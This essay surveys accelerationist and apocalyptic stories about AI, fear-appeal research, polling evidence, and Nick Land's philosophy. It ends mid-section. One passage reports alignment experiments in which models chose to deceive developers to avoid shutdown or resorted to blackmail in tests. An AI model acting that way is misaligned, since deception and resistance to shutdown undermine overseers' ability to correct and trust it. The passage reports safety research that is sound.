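# Accelerationist and apocalyptic stories about AI, and their effect on belief and political behaviour

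## Accelerationist and apocalyptic stories, and how their effects are measured

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 draws heavily on two stories, one accelerationist and one apocalyptic. Accelerationists want companies to build more capable systems as fast as they can. They expect medical advances and higher living standards, and they fear that a country that slows down will lose to China. People who tell the apocalyptic story warn that machines more capable than their makers could escape control and kill everyone. Each camp thinks the other's advice leads to disaster, and each doubts the other's motives. In September 2026 the news channel Africanews described accelerationists who call their opponents a doomsday "cult" and a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Critics of the accelerationists point out that they make their fortunes from the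 technology they praise.

Many people belong to neither camp. Texas Public Radio's guide from the same month, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, also lists ethicists who worry more about biased hiring software and mass surveillance, populist conservatives who distrust the technology companies, and a group that sees AI as a "normal technology" and rejects predictions of both utopia and doom.

Accelerationism is a family of views holding that societies should speed up capitalist or technological change to bring about a radically different society. Philosophers used the word, in contexts from readings of Marx to the work of the British philosopher Nick Land, well before anyone applied it to AI. An apocalyptic narrative is a story in which the present order ends in catastrophe, with or without a better world afterwards. Millennialism is the belief that a perfected age is coming, often after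 a catastrophe. Apocalyptic and millennialist beliefs overlap, but a person can hold one without the other. Someone who expects AI to gradually abolish disease and poverty is a millennialist who doesn't expect a catastrophe, while someone who expects human extinction holds an apocalyptic belief that leaves no room for a perfected age. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

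Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. For example, a 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses this survey as a benchmark. A journalist could accurately write that half of the researchers see at least a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe, or that half think humanity is at least 95 percent likely to avoid it, but the two versions leave readers with quite different impressions.

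These stories raise three separate questions: whether they are true, whether people believe them, and how believing them affects what people do. AI could pose a real risk of extinction even if hardly anyone takes it seriously, and a false prediction can still change how people vote.

### Why fear can lead to action or to withdrawal

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. Most of what researchers know about fear appeals comes from health campaigns on subjects like smoking, cancer screening and condoms, and for decades the results conflicted. Some frightened audiences followed the advice, while others ignored it or did the reverse. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both responses. The model builds on an older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's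 fear of it. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) set out the model's steps more fully.

A listener first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect them personally (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, the process stops there. Witte gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health and environmental authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and the remedy fairly easy, but the public barely responded. People assumed that their own homes had less radon than average, and they underestimated the harm.

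A listener who feels threatened then judges efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can take it. When the message gives no guidance on either, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs.

People's response depends on whether perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat. If it does, they try to reduce the danger, as when someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen wears it. Once the threat outweighs the efficacy, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down, or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them. Witte calls the point where this switch happens the critical point. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, while perceived efficacy determines whether they address the danger or the fear. So for an audience with moderate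 perceived efficacy, a warning should become more effective as it becomes more frightening, up to the critical point, and less effective after that.

Stories about the end of the world present the most severe threat possible and seldom offer anything that one person can do about it. Fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does, amounts to a response efficacy of zero. Witte's account therefore implies that a frightened fatalist will turn away from the message.

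The model fits political action less well than it fits individual health choices such as wearing sunscreen. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, alongside denial. That makes sense if the proper response to a danger is a private precaution, but these people can take few private precautions, and protest may be their only way to influence the danger itself. The same is true of nuclear war, climate change and AI, where nearly every useful response is collective. A citizen deciding whether to act has to guess whether enough others will join in and whether a government will listen, and the model doesn't obviously account for either guess.

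### What the fear experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, was the largest test of fear appeals up to its time. It pooled the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In every experiment, one group received a frightening message and a comparison group received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The outcome combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and a positive score meant movement in the direction the message recommended.

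The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. The statistic d is the difference between the average scores of the frightened group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.29 would be about 6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect. The effect is real but modest, and the two groups' scores overlap heavily.

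Messages that included a statement about efficacy did better (d = 0.43) than messages without one (d = 0.21). Even those without one had a positive effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear reliably backfired. This goes against some common advice, such as the warning in ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, that frightening health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. The predicted decline at high levels of fear did not appear either. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05, with a wide margin of error). This is weak evidence against Witte, who expects a decline only where efficacy is low or middling, because most of those experiments did not separate audiences by efficacy.

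A follow-up, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), pooled 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people to examine which kind of efficacy information matters. The overall effect was similar, at 0.31. It was larger when messages told people that the recommended action works (0.35) than when they didn't (0.18). Telling people they could carry out the action made no visible difference, but researchers have rarely varied that information on its own, so the question remains fairly open.

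Other specialists dispute that fear appeals reliably change behaviour. In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour. In the six that qualified, threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. The same three and two colleagues concluded in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that the evidence does not support any positive effect of fear appeals. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

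Part of this disagreement may come from assuming that people feel helpless whenever a message doesn't mention efficacy. People warned about tetanus already know that vaccines exist, but most people warned that AI may end humanity don't know of anything that would help. The effect of 0.21 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without efficacy statements therefore probably overstates how much a warning of extinction alone would do.

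There are other reasons not to apply the average to politics. Of the 248 samples, only 43 concerned something other than health, more than half consisted of university students, and at least 194 measured the outcome on the day of the message. Bigsby and Albarracín, who counted only intentions and behaviour, found an effect of just 0.06 on environmental topics, from 11 comparisons. A large political effect is still possible, but the overall average does not prove that there is one.

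### What each kind of evidence can prove

A single poll can show how many people gave a particular answer to a question at one time. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70 percent agreed. That result doesn't show why they agreed, or whether they would have agreed a year earlier.

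Repeating the poll shows whether opinion has changed, provided the question and the kind of people asked stay the same. Kestin and Soares put the same statement to a Harvard audience in March 2026, and 93 percent agreed before the event began. This does not show that agreement had risen by 23 points nationally, because people who choose to spend an evening on AI and extinction are not representative of American voters.

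Even a proper trend does not show what caused the change. Suppose a polling firm asks 2,000 adults on 1 September whether they worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and 40 percent say yes. On 10 September a group of scientists publishes a warning. On 12 September a faulty AI system shuts down a large hospital, and every news programme leads with the story. On 20 September the firm asks the same 2,000 people again, and 52 percent say yes. The two polls cannot show whether the warning, the shutdown or both caused the 12-point rise. Polls from the autumn of 2026 have the same weakness, because real warnings and real incidents came close together.

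Suppose the firm had instead sent the warning to a randomly chosen half of its 2,000 people on 10 September and kept it from the rest. Both halves started at 40 percent. On 20 September, 530 of the 1,000 who received the warning are worried, as are 510 of the 1,000 who did not, so the total is still 1,040. The second half rose by 11 points without seeing the warning, so the warning added about 2 points rather than 12. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the gap is about 4 points, so even that difference could be due to chance.

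Randomised survey experiments give the best evidence of cause because they assign participants to groups at random. The groups differ only by chance and by what they read, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the text. However, the setting is artificial. Participants read a message that they might have scrolled past at home, nobody argues back, and they usually answer within minutes. An experiment can therefore prove that a warning can change opinions without proving that it did so in the country at large.

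A correlation is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment. If people who fear AI more also give more money to campaigns against it, the fear may have led them to give, the campaigns may have increased their fear, or something else, such as following the news closely, may have caused both. Meta-analyses can have the same problem. Researchers randomly assigned people to frightening messages, but which studies included efficacy statements was not random. The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 could therefore reflect some other difference between the studies with such statements and those without, as Tannenbaum and colleagues caution about their own comparisons.

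A field study examines a real event, often by surveying people before and after it. Kestin and Soares did this at a public talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments in a longer conversation, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies go largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 leaving it unchanged. Estimates changed most among those who had known little about the subject.

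The short gap between the surveys is a strength, because an outside event, such as a hospital shutting down, is unlikely to have changed people's answers in the meantime. However, the study had no comparison group, and about half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the matched results. Those who answered had just spent an hour with a speaker whose view was plain, which may have nudged them towards it even on an anonymous form. Soares also had a stake in the result, as both speaker and co-author of the study. The rise probably reflects something that happened in the room, but it is unknown whether it lasted a week or would occur in people who would never attend such a talk.

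### Concern, salience, policy support and action

Each of these methods can measure several things, which writers on public opinion often confuse. Concern is how worried a person is about an issue. Salience is how important the person thinks the issue is compared with others. Policy support is approval of a particular measure, such as a licensing law for AI companies. Action is anything the person does about the issue, from writing to a legislator to changing a vote.

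People can consider a risk important without thinking it likely. At Harvard, 93 percent of the matched audience agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only 57 percent put its probability at 40 percent or more. These views are consistent, since even a small chance of extinction may well deserve attention. But respondents could agree without having to choose between AI and other concerns, such as the price of food.

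People often don't act on their beliefs, even when acting is easy. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

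Political action is even harder to detect, because so few people take it. If 1 percent of adults contact a legislator about AI, a poll of 1,000 will include about ten of them. If a warning doubled that share in a country of 200 million adults, 2 million more people would contact a legislator, but the next poll would include only about twenty, an increase that could be mistaken for noise.

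## Accelerationist philosophy from Marx to Nick Land and his critics

Accelerationism began as an argument about capitalism, and AI entered it only gradually. Scholars usually divide its history into three waves. French philosophers wrote the first texts in the years after the student protests and workers' strikes of May 1968. The second wave came in the 1990s from a group at the University of Warwick, in which Nick Land became the dominant figure. The third came in the 2010s from left-wing writers who hoped to turn capitalist technology against capitalism. Land's version is the most relevant to the present debate because it is both accelerationist and apocalyptic. He predicted that capitalism would produce machines that displace humanity, and he saw no reason to prevent it.

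### Marx, Deleuze and Guattari, and Lyotard

In January 1848 Karl Marx gave a speech in Brussels about tariffs, *On the Question of Free Trade*. Britain had recently repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and the manufacturers behind the repeal had promised workers cheaper bread. Marx replied that employers would use cheaper bread to cut wages, and that machinery would make matters worse. He said that 36 factories in Manchester employed 1,088 cotton spinners in 1829 but only 448 in 1841, and that the 448 tended over 53,000 more spindles than the larger workforce had.

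Yet Marx ended by supporting free trade. He argued that tariffs gave workers something other than their employers to blame for their poverty and helped to preserve the existing order. Free trade would break up old nationalities and push the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme, hastening revolution, and he supported it "in this revolutionary sense alone". Looking back in 1888, Friedrich Engels emphasised production more, arguing that industry would outgrow capitalist institutions soonest under free trade and make a social revolution unavoidable. Both men expected the workers to win in the end. Later accelerationists kept the idea that capitalism undermines itself, but some no longer expected the workers to win.

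In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked where a revolutionary path might lie. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wondered whether to do the opposite and go further "in the movement of the market", borrowing Friedrich Nietzsche's phrase "accelerate the process". They phrased most of this as a question and qualified it with "perhaps". Accelerationists have quoted the passage ever since, often as if it were a plain recommendation.

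Deleuze and Guattari wanted to take deterritorialization further. This is their word for pulling an activity loose from the place, custom or rule that used to fix it. Suppose the families of a village bake a sweet loaf once a year, for their saint's day, and custom determines who makes it and who eats it. Then a supermarket chain starts selling the same loaf every day to anyone with two euros, and the custom no longer matters. But the chain also prints a drawing of the village on the wrapper, registers the loaf's name as a trademark and sues a rival for using it. Deleuze and Guattari call this reterritorialization, because the market has tied the loaf to a new set of rules. They thought capitalism always does both, and much of the later dispute over Land is about whether it has to.

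In *Libidinal Economy* (1974), Jean-François Lyotard rejected the Marxist description of factory workers as victims. He claimed that the English poor who went into the mines and foundries had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies, their families and their old peasant identity. He expected this to offend readers, and invited them to spit on him. If he was right, nobody could oppose capitalism from a position outside it, because the desires of the people it exploited were already part of it. But he cited no miner who had said anything similar, and he later called the work his evil book. These French texts had little political effect at the time. The education scholar David R. Cole thinks they influenced only some scattered art practices.

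### Land and the Warwick group

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit formed at Warwick in the mid-1990s. Spike Art Magazine calls Land, who taught philosophy there, its founder, but other accounts give that role to the cultural theorist Sadie Plant. The critic Mark Fisher and the musician Steve Goodman also belonged to its circle. Members read Deleuze and Guattari alongside William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and listened to jungle, a fast electronic dance music full of samples from science fiction films. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* describes the result as a quasi-mystical theory of technological capital that combined philosophy, cybernetics and occultism. Land left the university, suffered a breakdown after heavy amphetamine use, and dropped out of sight in the early 2000s. The group disappeared at about the same time.

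Land took his central idea from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Cybernetics distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Damping (negative) feedback corrects any departure from a target. If a room is at 16 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20 and the heating closes half of the remaining gap every hour, the room warms to 18 degrees, then 19, then 19.5, and levels off near 20. Amplifying (positive) feedback makes a departure larger. A factory owner who starts with 100 machines and spends the profits on 10 percent more every year has 110 after one year, about 259 after ten and more than 11,700 after fifty. If better machines also raise the growth rate by one percentage point each year, the owner has about 386 after ten years instead of 259.

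Land applied this to the whole of modern history. He gave a short statement of the thesis in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, an essay available on the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017). Together with his earlier writing, it amounts to four claims:

1. Capital is an amplifying loop. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and the loop has no goal beyond its own growth.
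2. Human purposes act as brakes. Welfare, regulation, tradition and democratic politics all try to hold the loop near some state that people find tolerable.
3. The brakes fail as the loop speeds up. Institutions need time to decide, and they have less and less of it.
4. The loop ends in machine intelligence that no longer needs people. Mankind is capital's "temporary host, not its master".

The philosopher Patrick Gamez argued in 2025 that Land treats capitalism as itself a form of artificial intelligence, and that free-market economists had prepared the way for this view. Friedrich Hayek described the market as a mechanism that gathers knowledge scattered among millions of people and turns it into prices. If markets already process knowledge in this way, computers that take over more of that work continue a centuries-old trend. Vincent Le, who has written a book on Land, reads him as expecting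 superintelligent machines to turn on the humans who try to keep them subordinate.

The other claims do not follow from the first. A tax that takes half of the factory's profits cuts its growth to 5 percent a year and leaves it with about 163 machines after ten years. The tax slows the loop without stopping it, which is how Land sees most politics. A law that caps the factory at 150 machines does stop it, so the argument depends on whether societies can still pass and enforce such laws. Land asserts that it is probably too late. The Italian theorist Franco Berardi objected that a tendency within capitalism need not run to its end just because it could, since people may slow or block it.

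Land's story fits the definition of an apocalyptic narrative. In "Meltdown" (1994), he describes a "technocapital singularity" that begins in China and overwhelms the old Western powers. A singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he writes. Land welcomed this outcome, while many people who now warn about AI fear something similar and want to prevent it. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay by Le, contrasts him with the terrorists and technology entrepreneurs who see accelerationism as a revolutionary weapon, and presents his work as much darker.

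A reader could accept the forecast and still think the outcome terrible. To welcome it, Land needs a further premise, that intelligence matters more than the species that happens to carry it. Maya B. Kronic, who edited Land's writings, describes this attitude as being "on the side of intelligence" and giving up all caution about what capital does to human beings. The critic Steven Shaviro compared it to Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages side with their captors.

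Land's views also changed over time. According to Verso's *On Nick Land*, he once drew a parallel between capital and Immanuel Kant's philosophy, because both apply forms fixed in advance to each new case. Le considers this a left-wing criticism that Land had abandoned by the early 1990s, though Kronic denies that Land was ever left-wing. Rios (2025) notes in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* that Land now tends to distance himself from his 1990s texts and has described them as belonging to "another life".

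### Hyperstition

The Warwick group also theorised that a story like Land's might help to bring about the events in it. They called a fiction that does this a hyperstition. Land distinguished hyperstitions, which make themselves real, from superstitions, which he defined as merely false beliefs.

A hyperstition resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, an idea that the sociologist Robert Merton made famous in 1948 with the example of a bank run. Depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. They have to believe the rumour, and they act to protect themselves, whereas a hyperstition can start as open fiction that nobody believes and works by attracting people who want to build the thing it describes. Land's example was cyberspace. Gibson made up the word for his stories in the early 1980s, and on Land's account the idea drew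 in investment that helped turn it into a real technology. The process is an amplifying loop, because each partial success makes the fiction more plausible and attracts more money.

Simon O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, connects hyperstition with what he calls myth-science, the production of alternative fictions that help create a different kind of person. The group's own version of hyperstition was more extravagant, since they wrote as if the future acted on the past to bring itself about. Novels, readers and investors are enough to explain the cyberspace example, without any influence from the future.

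The modest version has problems too. Researchers had connected distant computers years before Gibson wrote about cyberspace, and they might have built much the same internet without him. People also remember the fictions that came true more readily than those that didn't. Science fiction featured personal jetpacks and holidays on the moon for decades, and plenty of engineers wanted to make them real, but neither became common.

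Researchers can test part of the idea by training similar language models on different stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch and gave them scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1 percent of the text, raised the figure to 51 percent. Removing most text about AI lowered it to 31 percent, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent. But the bad examples made no difference on a second set of questions that the added documents did not cover, and after further training as an assistant, the model trained on them did slightly better than the ordinary one. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining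 generalize?* described a similar experiment on a larger model. The stories affected its answers to similar questions, but made no clear difference on average when it worked as an agent. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success with good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they cut a model's rate of blackmail in a test from 65 to 19 percent with documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AIs. They think the model had most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Such effects can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used documents to teach a model to put a charter of rules above profit, which it then did 90 percent of the time. When 2 percent of the later training examples favoured profit, that fell to 13 percent. Stories about AI can therefore influence how a model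 behaves, but the evidence that stories about misbehaving AIs do lasting harm is weak.

### Left-accelerationism and the Dark Enlightenment

The British theorist Benjamin Noys, an opponent of accelerationism, gave it its name in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, where he applied the word to Deleuze and Guattari, Lyotard and the sociologist Jean Baudrillard. In a passage reprinted on the reference site Monoskop, Noys starts from Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Noys reads the French writers as answering that one should crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself.

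Alex Williams took up the definition in a 2013 essay for e-flux, and the same year he and Nick Srnicek published a *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*. Cunningham's *A Marxist Heresy* describes how a critical label became the basis of a new left-wing programme. Williams and Srnicek thought that the left had lost the ability to imagine a future. They blamed what they called folk politics, a preference for local projects, protest and direct action that could never match the scale of global capitalism.

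In their manifesto, Williams and Srnicek called on the left to keep the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built and put them to common use. They wanted economic planning with modern computing, and cited Project Cybersyn, the Chilean government's attempt in the early 1970s to manage state industry through a computer network. In the medium term, they wanted to build a network of left-wing institutions to develop ideas, like the one free-market economists had built after the Second World War. They also wanted to give the public more control over the media and unite scattered groups of workers into a class with real power. They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moved fast, they said, but always in the same direction, and its inventiveness went into slightly better consumer gadgets.

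Land replied in his 2017 essay that they had drawn a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He argued that anything able to keep society accelerating is capital by its nature, so an unambiguous left-accelerationism can never gain momentum. This argument depends partly on how he defines capital. If the word means whatever accelerates society, a publicly owned laboratory that invents quickly counts as capital too, and Land wins the argument without showing that public ownership slows anything down. His argument also fits history less well than he allows, because governments paid for much of the early work on computers and the internet.

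Left-accelerationism did not last as a movement. Srnicek and Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" from their next book, *Inventing the Future* (2015), which called for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income. The Paris End (2026) finds that accelerationism has become somewhat mainstream through AI, while its left wing has faded.

Land had meanwhile moved to China, and his politics had shifted to the far right. His essay series *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) built on the work of Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer and blogger who wants to replace democracy with states run like companies, each under a chief executive. Residents who disliked their state could leave for another, but they could not vote. The series gave its name to a movement that rejects equality as well as democracy. These ideas connect fairly directly with Land's earlier work, since he had always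 seen democratic politics as a brake on the process. Still, if nobody can stop the process, it is not obvious why anyone should care how states are organised. Land could answer that politics affects its timing, but he would then be conceding some of the human influence that his theory plays down.

Land's reputation has grown since then. According to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint" of his thinking. Effective accelerationism, the pro-AI movement that began online in 2022, borrowed some of Land's ideas. Far-right militants use "accelerationism" to mean a strategy of bringing about collapse through violence, which has little in common with the philosophy.

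### Whether accelerationism means making things worse

Many people use "accelerationism" to mean making life under capitalism so bad that the public revolts. In November 2016, for example, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek said that if he were American he would vote for Donald Trump, despite disliking him, because Trump was more likely to disrupt the status quo. Several commentators called this accelerationist.

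Noys is partly responsible for the confusion. His 2010 passage called the French texts an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the politics of the worst, and summarized their logic as "the worse the better". In 2019 the philosophers James Trafford and Peter Wolfendale traced the misconception to that description. Kronic has said that no accelerationist author ever recommended sharpening the contradictions of capitalism. That may go too far, since Armen Avanessian, Kronic's co-editor on *#Accelerate*, the movement's main anthology, said that all accelerationist thought rests on countering those contradictions by aggravating them. Marx's speech also comes close to recommending this, since he expected free trade to hurt workers and supported it anyway.

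However, the common meaning does not fit most of the main texts. Deleuze and Guattari wanted to loosen the hold of old rules and identities, and poverty does not reliably do that. Williams and Srnicek wanted people to work less and live better. Land sees no need for a popular revolt, because he thinks capital transforms society more thoroughly than any revolution could. These writers all believe that some process within capitalism leads beyond the present order if it goes far enough. They disagree about which process this is, and whether people will benefit.

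### The objections of Noys and Fisher

Noys's *Malign Velocities* (2014) describes the core accelerationist claim as the belief that the only way out of capitalism is to take it further. Noys rejects this belief. He sees it as a symptom of how painful work under capitalism has become, because people who cannot escape the machine start to dream of merging with it.

Noys restated his case for a new edition. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), he grants that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of technology, but thinks they mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical love. He argues that they turned technology into a mythic force and so lost sight of who owns and controls it. He blames much of this on Nietzsche's influence, which he thinks led the left wing as well as the right to favour myth and will over reason. He admits that his own earlier criticism relied too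 heavily on will and choice.

Noys's best argument is the one about control. It works well against Land, who thinks control is impossible and hardly wants it, but less well against Williams and Srnicek, whose manifesto is largely about who should control technology. His complaint about Nietzsche is weaker, since an idea can be sound whatever its origins. Ray Brassier, a philosopher close to the left wing of the movement, gave a defence that does not depend on myth. He argued that there is no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves and their world. *Machines and potentialities to liberate the accelerationist discourse* answers Noys differently, arguing that his label reduced the whole movement to a reactionary love of capital, and that Land's fame has since crowded out readings that aim at emancipation.

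Mark Fisher, who had belonged to the Warwick group and once called Land "our Nietzsche", also criticised him. Fisher remained sympathetic to a left-wing accelerationism until his death in 2017, and he described the group's outlook in retrospect as "a kind of exuberant anti-politics" that celebrated the irrelevance of human agency. His main objection was that Land had kept only half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory. In the example of the village loaf, Land sees the supermarket dissolve the custom but ignores the trademark and the picture on the wrapper, which tie the bread to tradition again. Fisher thought that capitalism could not do without this second movement. In his view, it keeps producing new gadgets alongside old miseries, such as iPhones alongside food banks, and it can never discard its human face because it needs people to work, buy and believe in it. He also thought that culture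 under capitalism had slowed down, with films and music recycling earlier decades, contrary to Land's prediction that everything would speed up.

Fisher died before chatbots that could write essays and computer code became common, and rapid progress in AI has weakened his case about stagnation, at least in technology. His point about the human face holds up better, since AI companies still depend on customers, courts and governments, and give their products friendly names and manners. Land's essay contains a reply to this, that capital sheds everything except acceleration "at some stage of its intensification process". He doesn't say when that stage will come, so capital's continued dependence on people can't prove him wrong. Reza Negarestani, a philosopher whom Land once inspired, attacked this kind of thinking in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025),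 arguing that a position made immune to reasons no longer deserves a polite answer.

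## Destruction and renewal in stories about intelligent machines

Nick Land expected machines to displace humanity and promised people nothing afterwards. In most older stories about the end of the world, by contrast, destruction clears the way for something better, and the people who tell the story expect to live to enjoy it. Scholars of religion have found the same sequence in much writing about intelligent machines. Some critics of AI warnings go further and conclude that the warnings are a religion in disguise.

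### The plot of a millennial movement

The historian Norman Cohn gave the classic account of this plot in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a study of religious revolts in medieval and sixteenth-century Europe. Cohn found that the rebels expected a salvation that the faithful would enjoy together, on earth rather than in heaven. It would come soon and suddenly, with the help of supernatural powers, and make life perfect, not just better.

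One of Cohn's main cases is the German city of Münster. Radical Anabaptists, Protestants who rejected infant baptism, took control of it in February 1534. Their prophet Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, announced that the world would perish before Easter and only Münster would survive, as the New Jerusalem. His followers drove out residents who refused a second baptism and abolished private money. On Easter Sunday Matthys led a handful of men against the army besieging the city, and the soldiers killed him. The movement survived his death and his failed prophecy. A young tailor from Leiden declared himself king, and the city held out for another year.

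Münster had every part of the plot: a corrupt present, an imminent break, a small group who would be saved, and a perfected world. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, the sociologist James Hughes (2008) finds the same plot well beyond Christianity. His cases include Chinese peasants who followed rebels claiming to be the coming Buddha, as well as revolutionary socialism and fascism, which promised a new world in the name of science or the nation.

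Christians disagree about how Christ's thousand-year kingdom will begin. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ returns and founds it. Postmillennialists expect believers to build it gradually before he returns. Susannah Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, reads the hopeful view of technology as a secular form of postmillennialism, because in that view people create a golden age through their own work.

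### Technology as a means of salvation

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineering has had religious aims for about a thousand years. Early Christians mostly thought that crafts such as weaving and metalwork had no bearing on salvation. Noble dates the change to the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena wrote that such skills belonged to humanity's original likeness to God. People could then hope to use technology to recover some of what Adam had lost. Noble follows this hope through Francis Bacon to the builders of atomic weapons, spacecraft and AI, and complains that engineers in search of transcendence neglect ordinary human needs. His many quotations show that some engineers talked this way, but they are weaker evidence that religious hopes, rather than money or war, decided what engineers built.

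In a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by roboticists and AI researchers with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The apocalypses, he argued, express alienation from a world ruled by the wrong powers, and promise the faithful a new world and new, purified bodies to live in it. Geraci found all of this in the popular books too. In their version, the corrupt present is the human body, which ages, forgets and dies. The new world runs on computers, people enter it as software, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees that it will come.

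In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, notices no difference, and lets the surgeon remove the layer. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. The old body dies, and the patient wakes up in a machine. This procedure, a form of mind uploading, depends on the disputed assumption that a program which behaves like a person is that person. In his later book *Robot*, Moravec described a saved remnant, the people who became machines, and expected them to spread into space. He warned that anyone who lingered on Earth might end up as raw material for something faster.

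The idea of an imminent break came from mathematicians. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann said that technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". In the 1960s I. J. Good added a mechanism, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Crockford recounts that in 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and by 2030 at the latest. Vinge did not promise a perfected world and thought that humanity might die out. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, was more optimistic in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extended the historical growth of computing power into the future, put the singularity in 2045, and expected it to end disease and involuntary death. He saw the resemblance to religion and included a joke photograph of himself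 as a street prophet.

People who believe in such a climax have long disagreed about whether to hasten it. Thomas Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* traces the disagreement to an old association between perfection and death, seen in the shared root of the Greek words for "perfect" and "end". In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit wanted to become divine at once, and concluded that moral rules only held them back. Moynihan calls them the spiritual accelerationists of their day. Like Land, they treated restraint as an obstacle to something greater than humanity, but they expected to become that thing themselves.

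### Hughes's four errors

Hughes helped to run the World Transhumanist Association, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, so he did not want to discredit such hopes. He wanted to keep their energy and remove their typical mistakes. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists four such mistakes.

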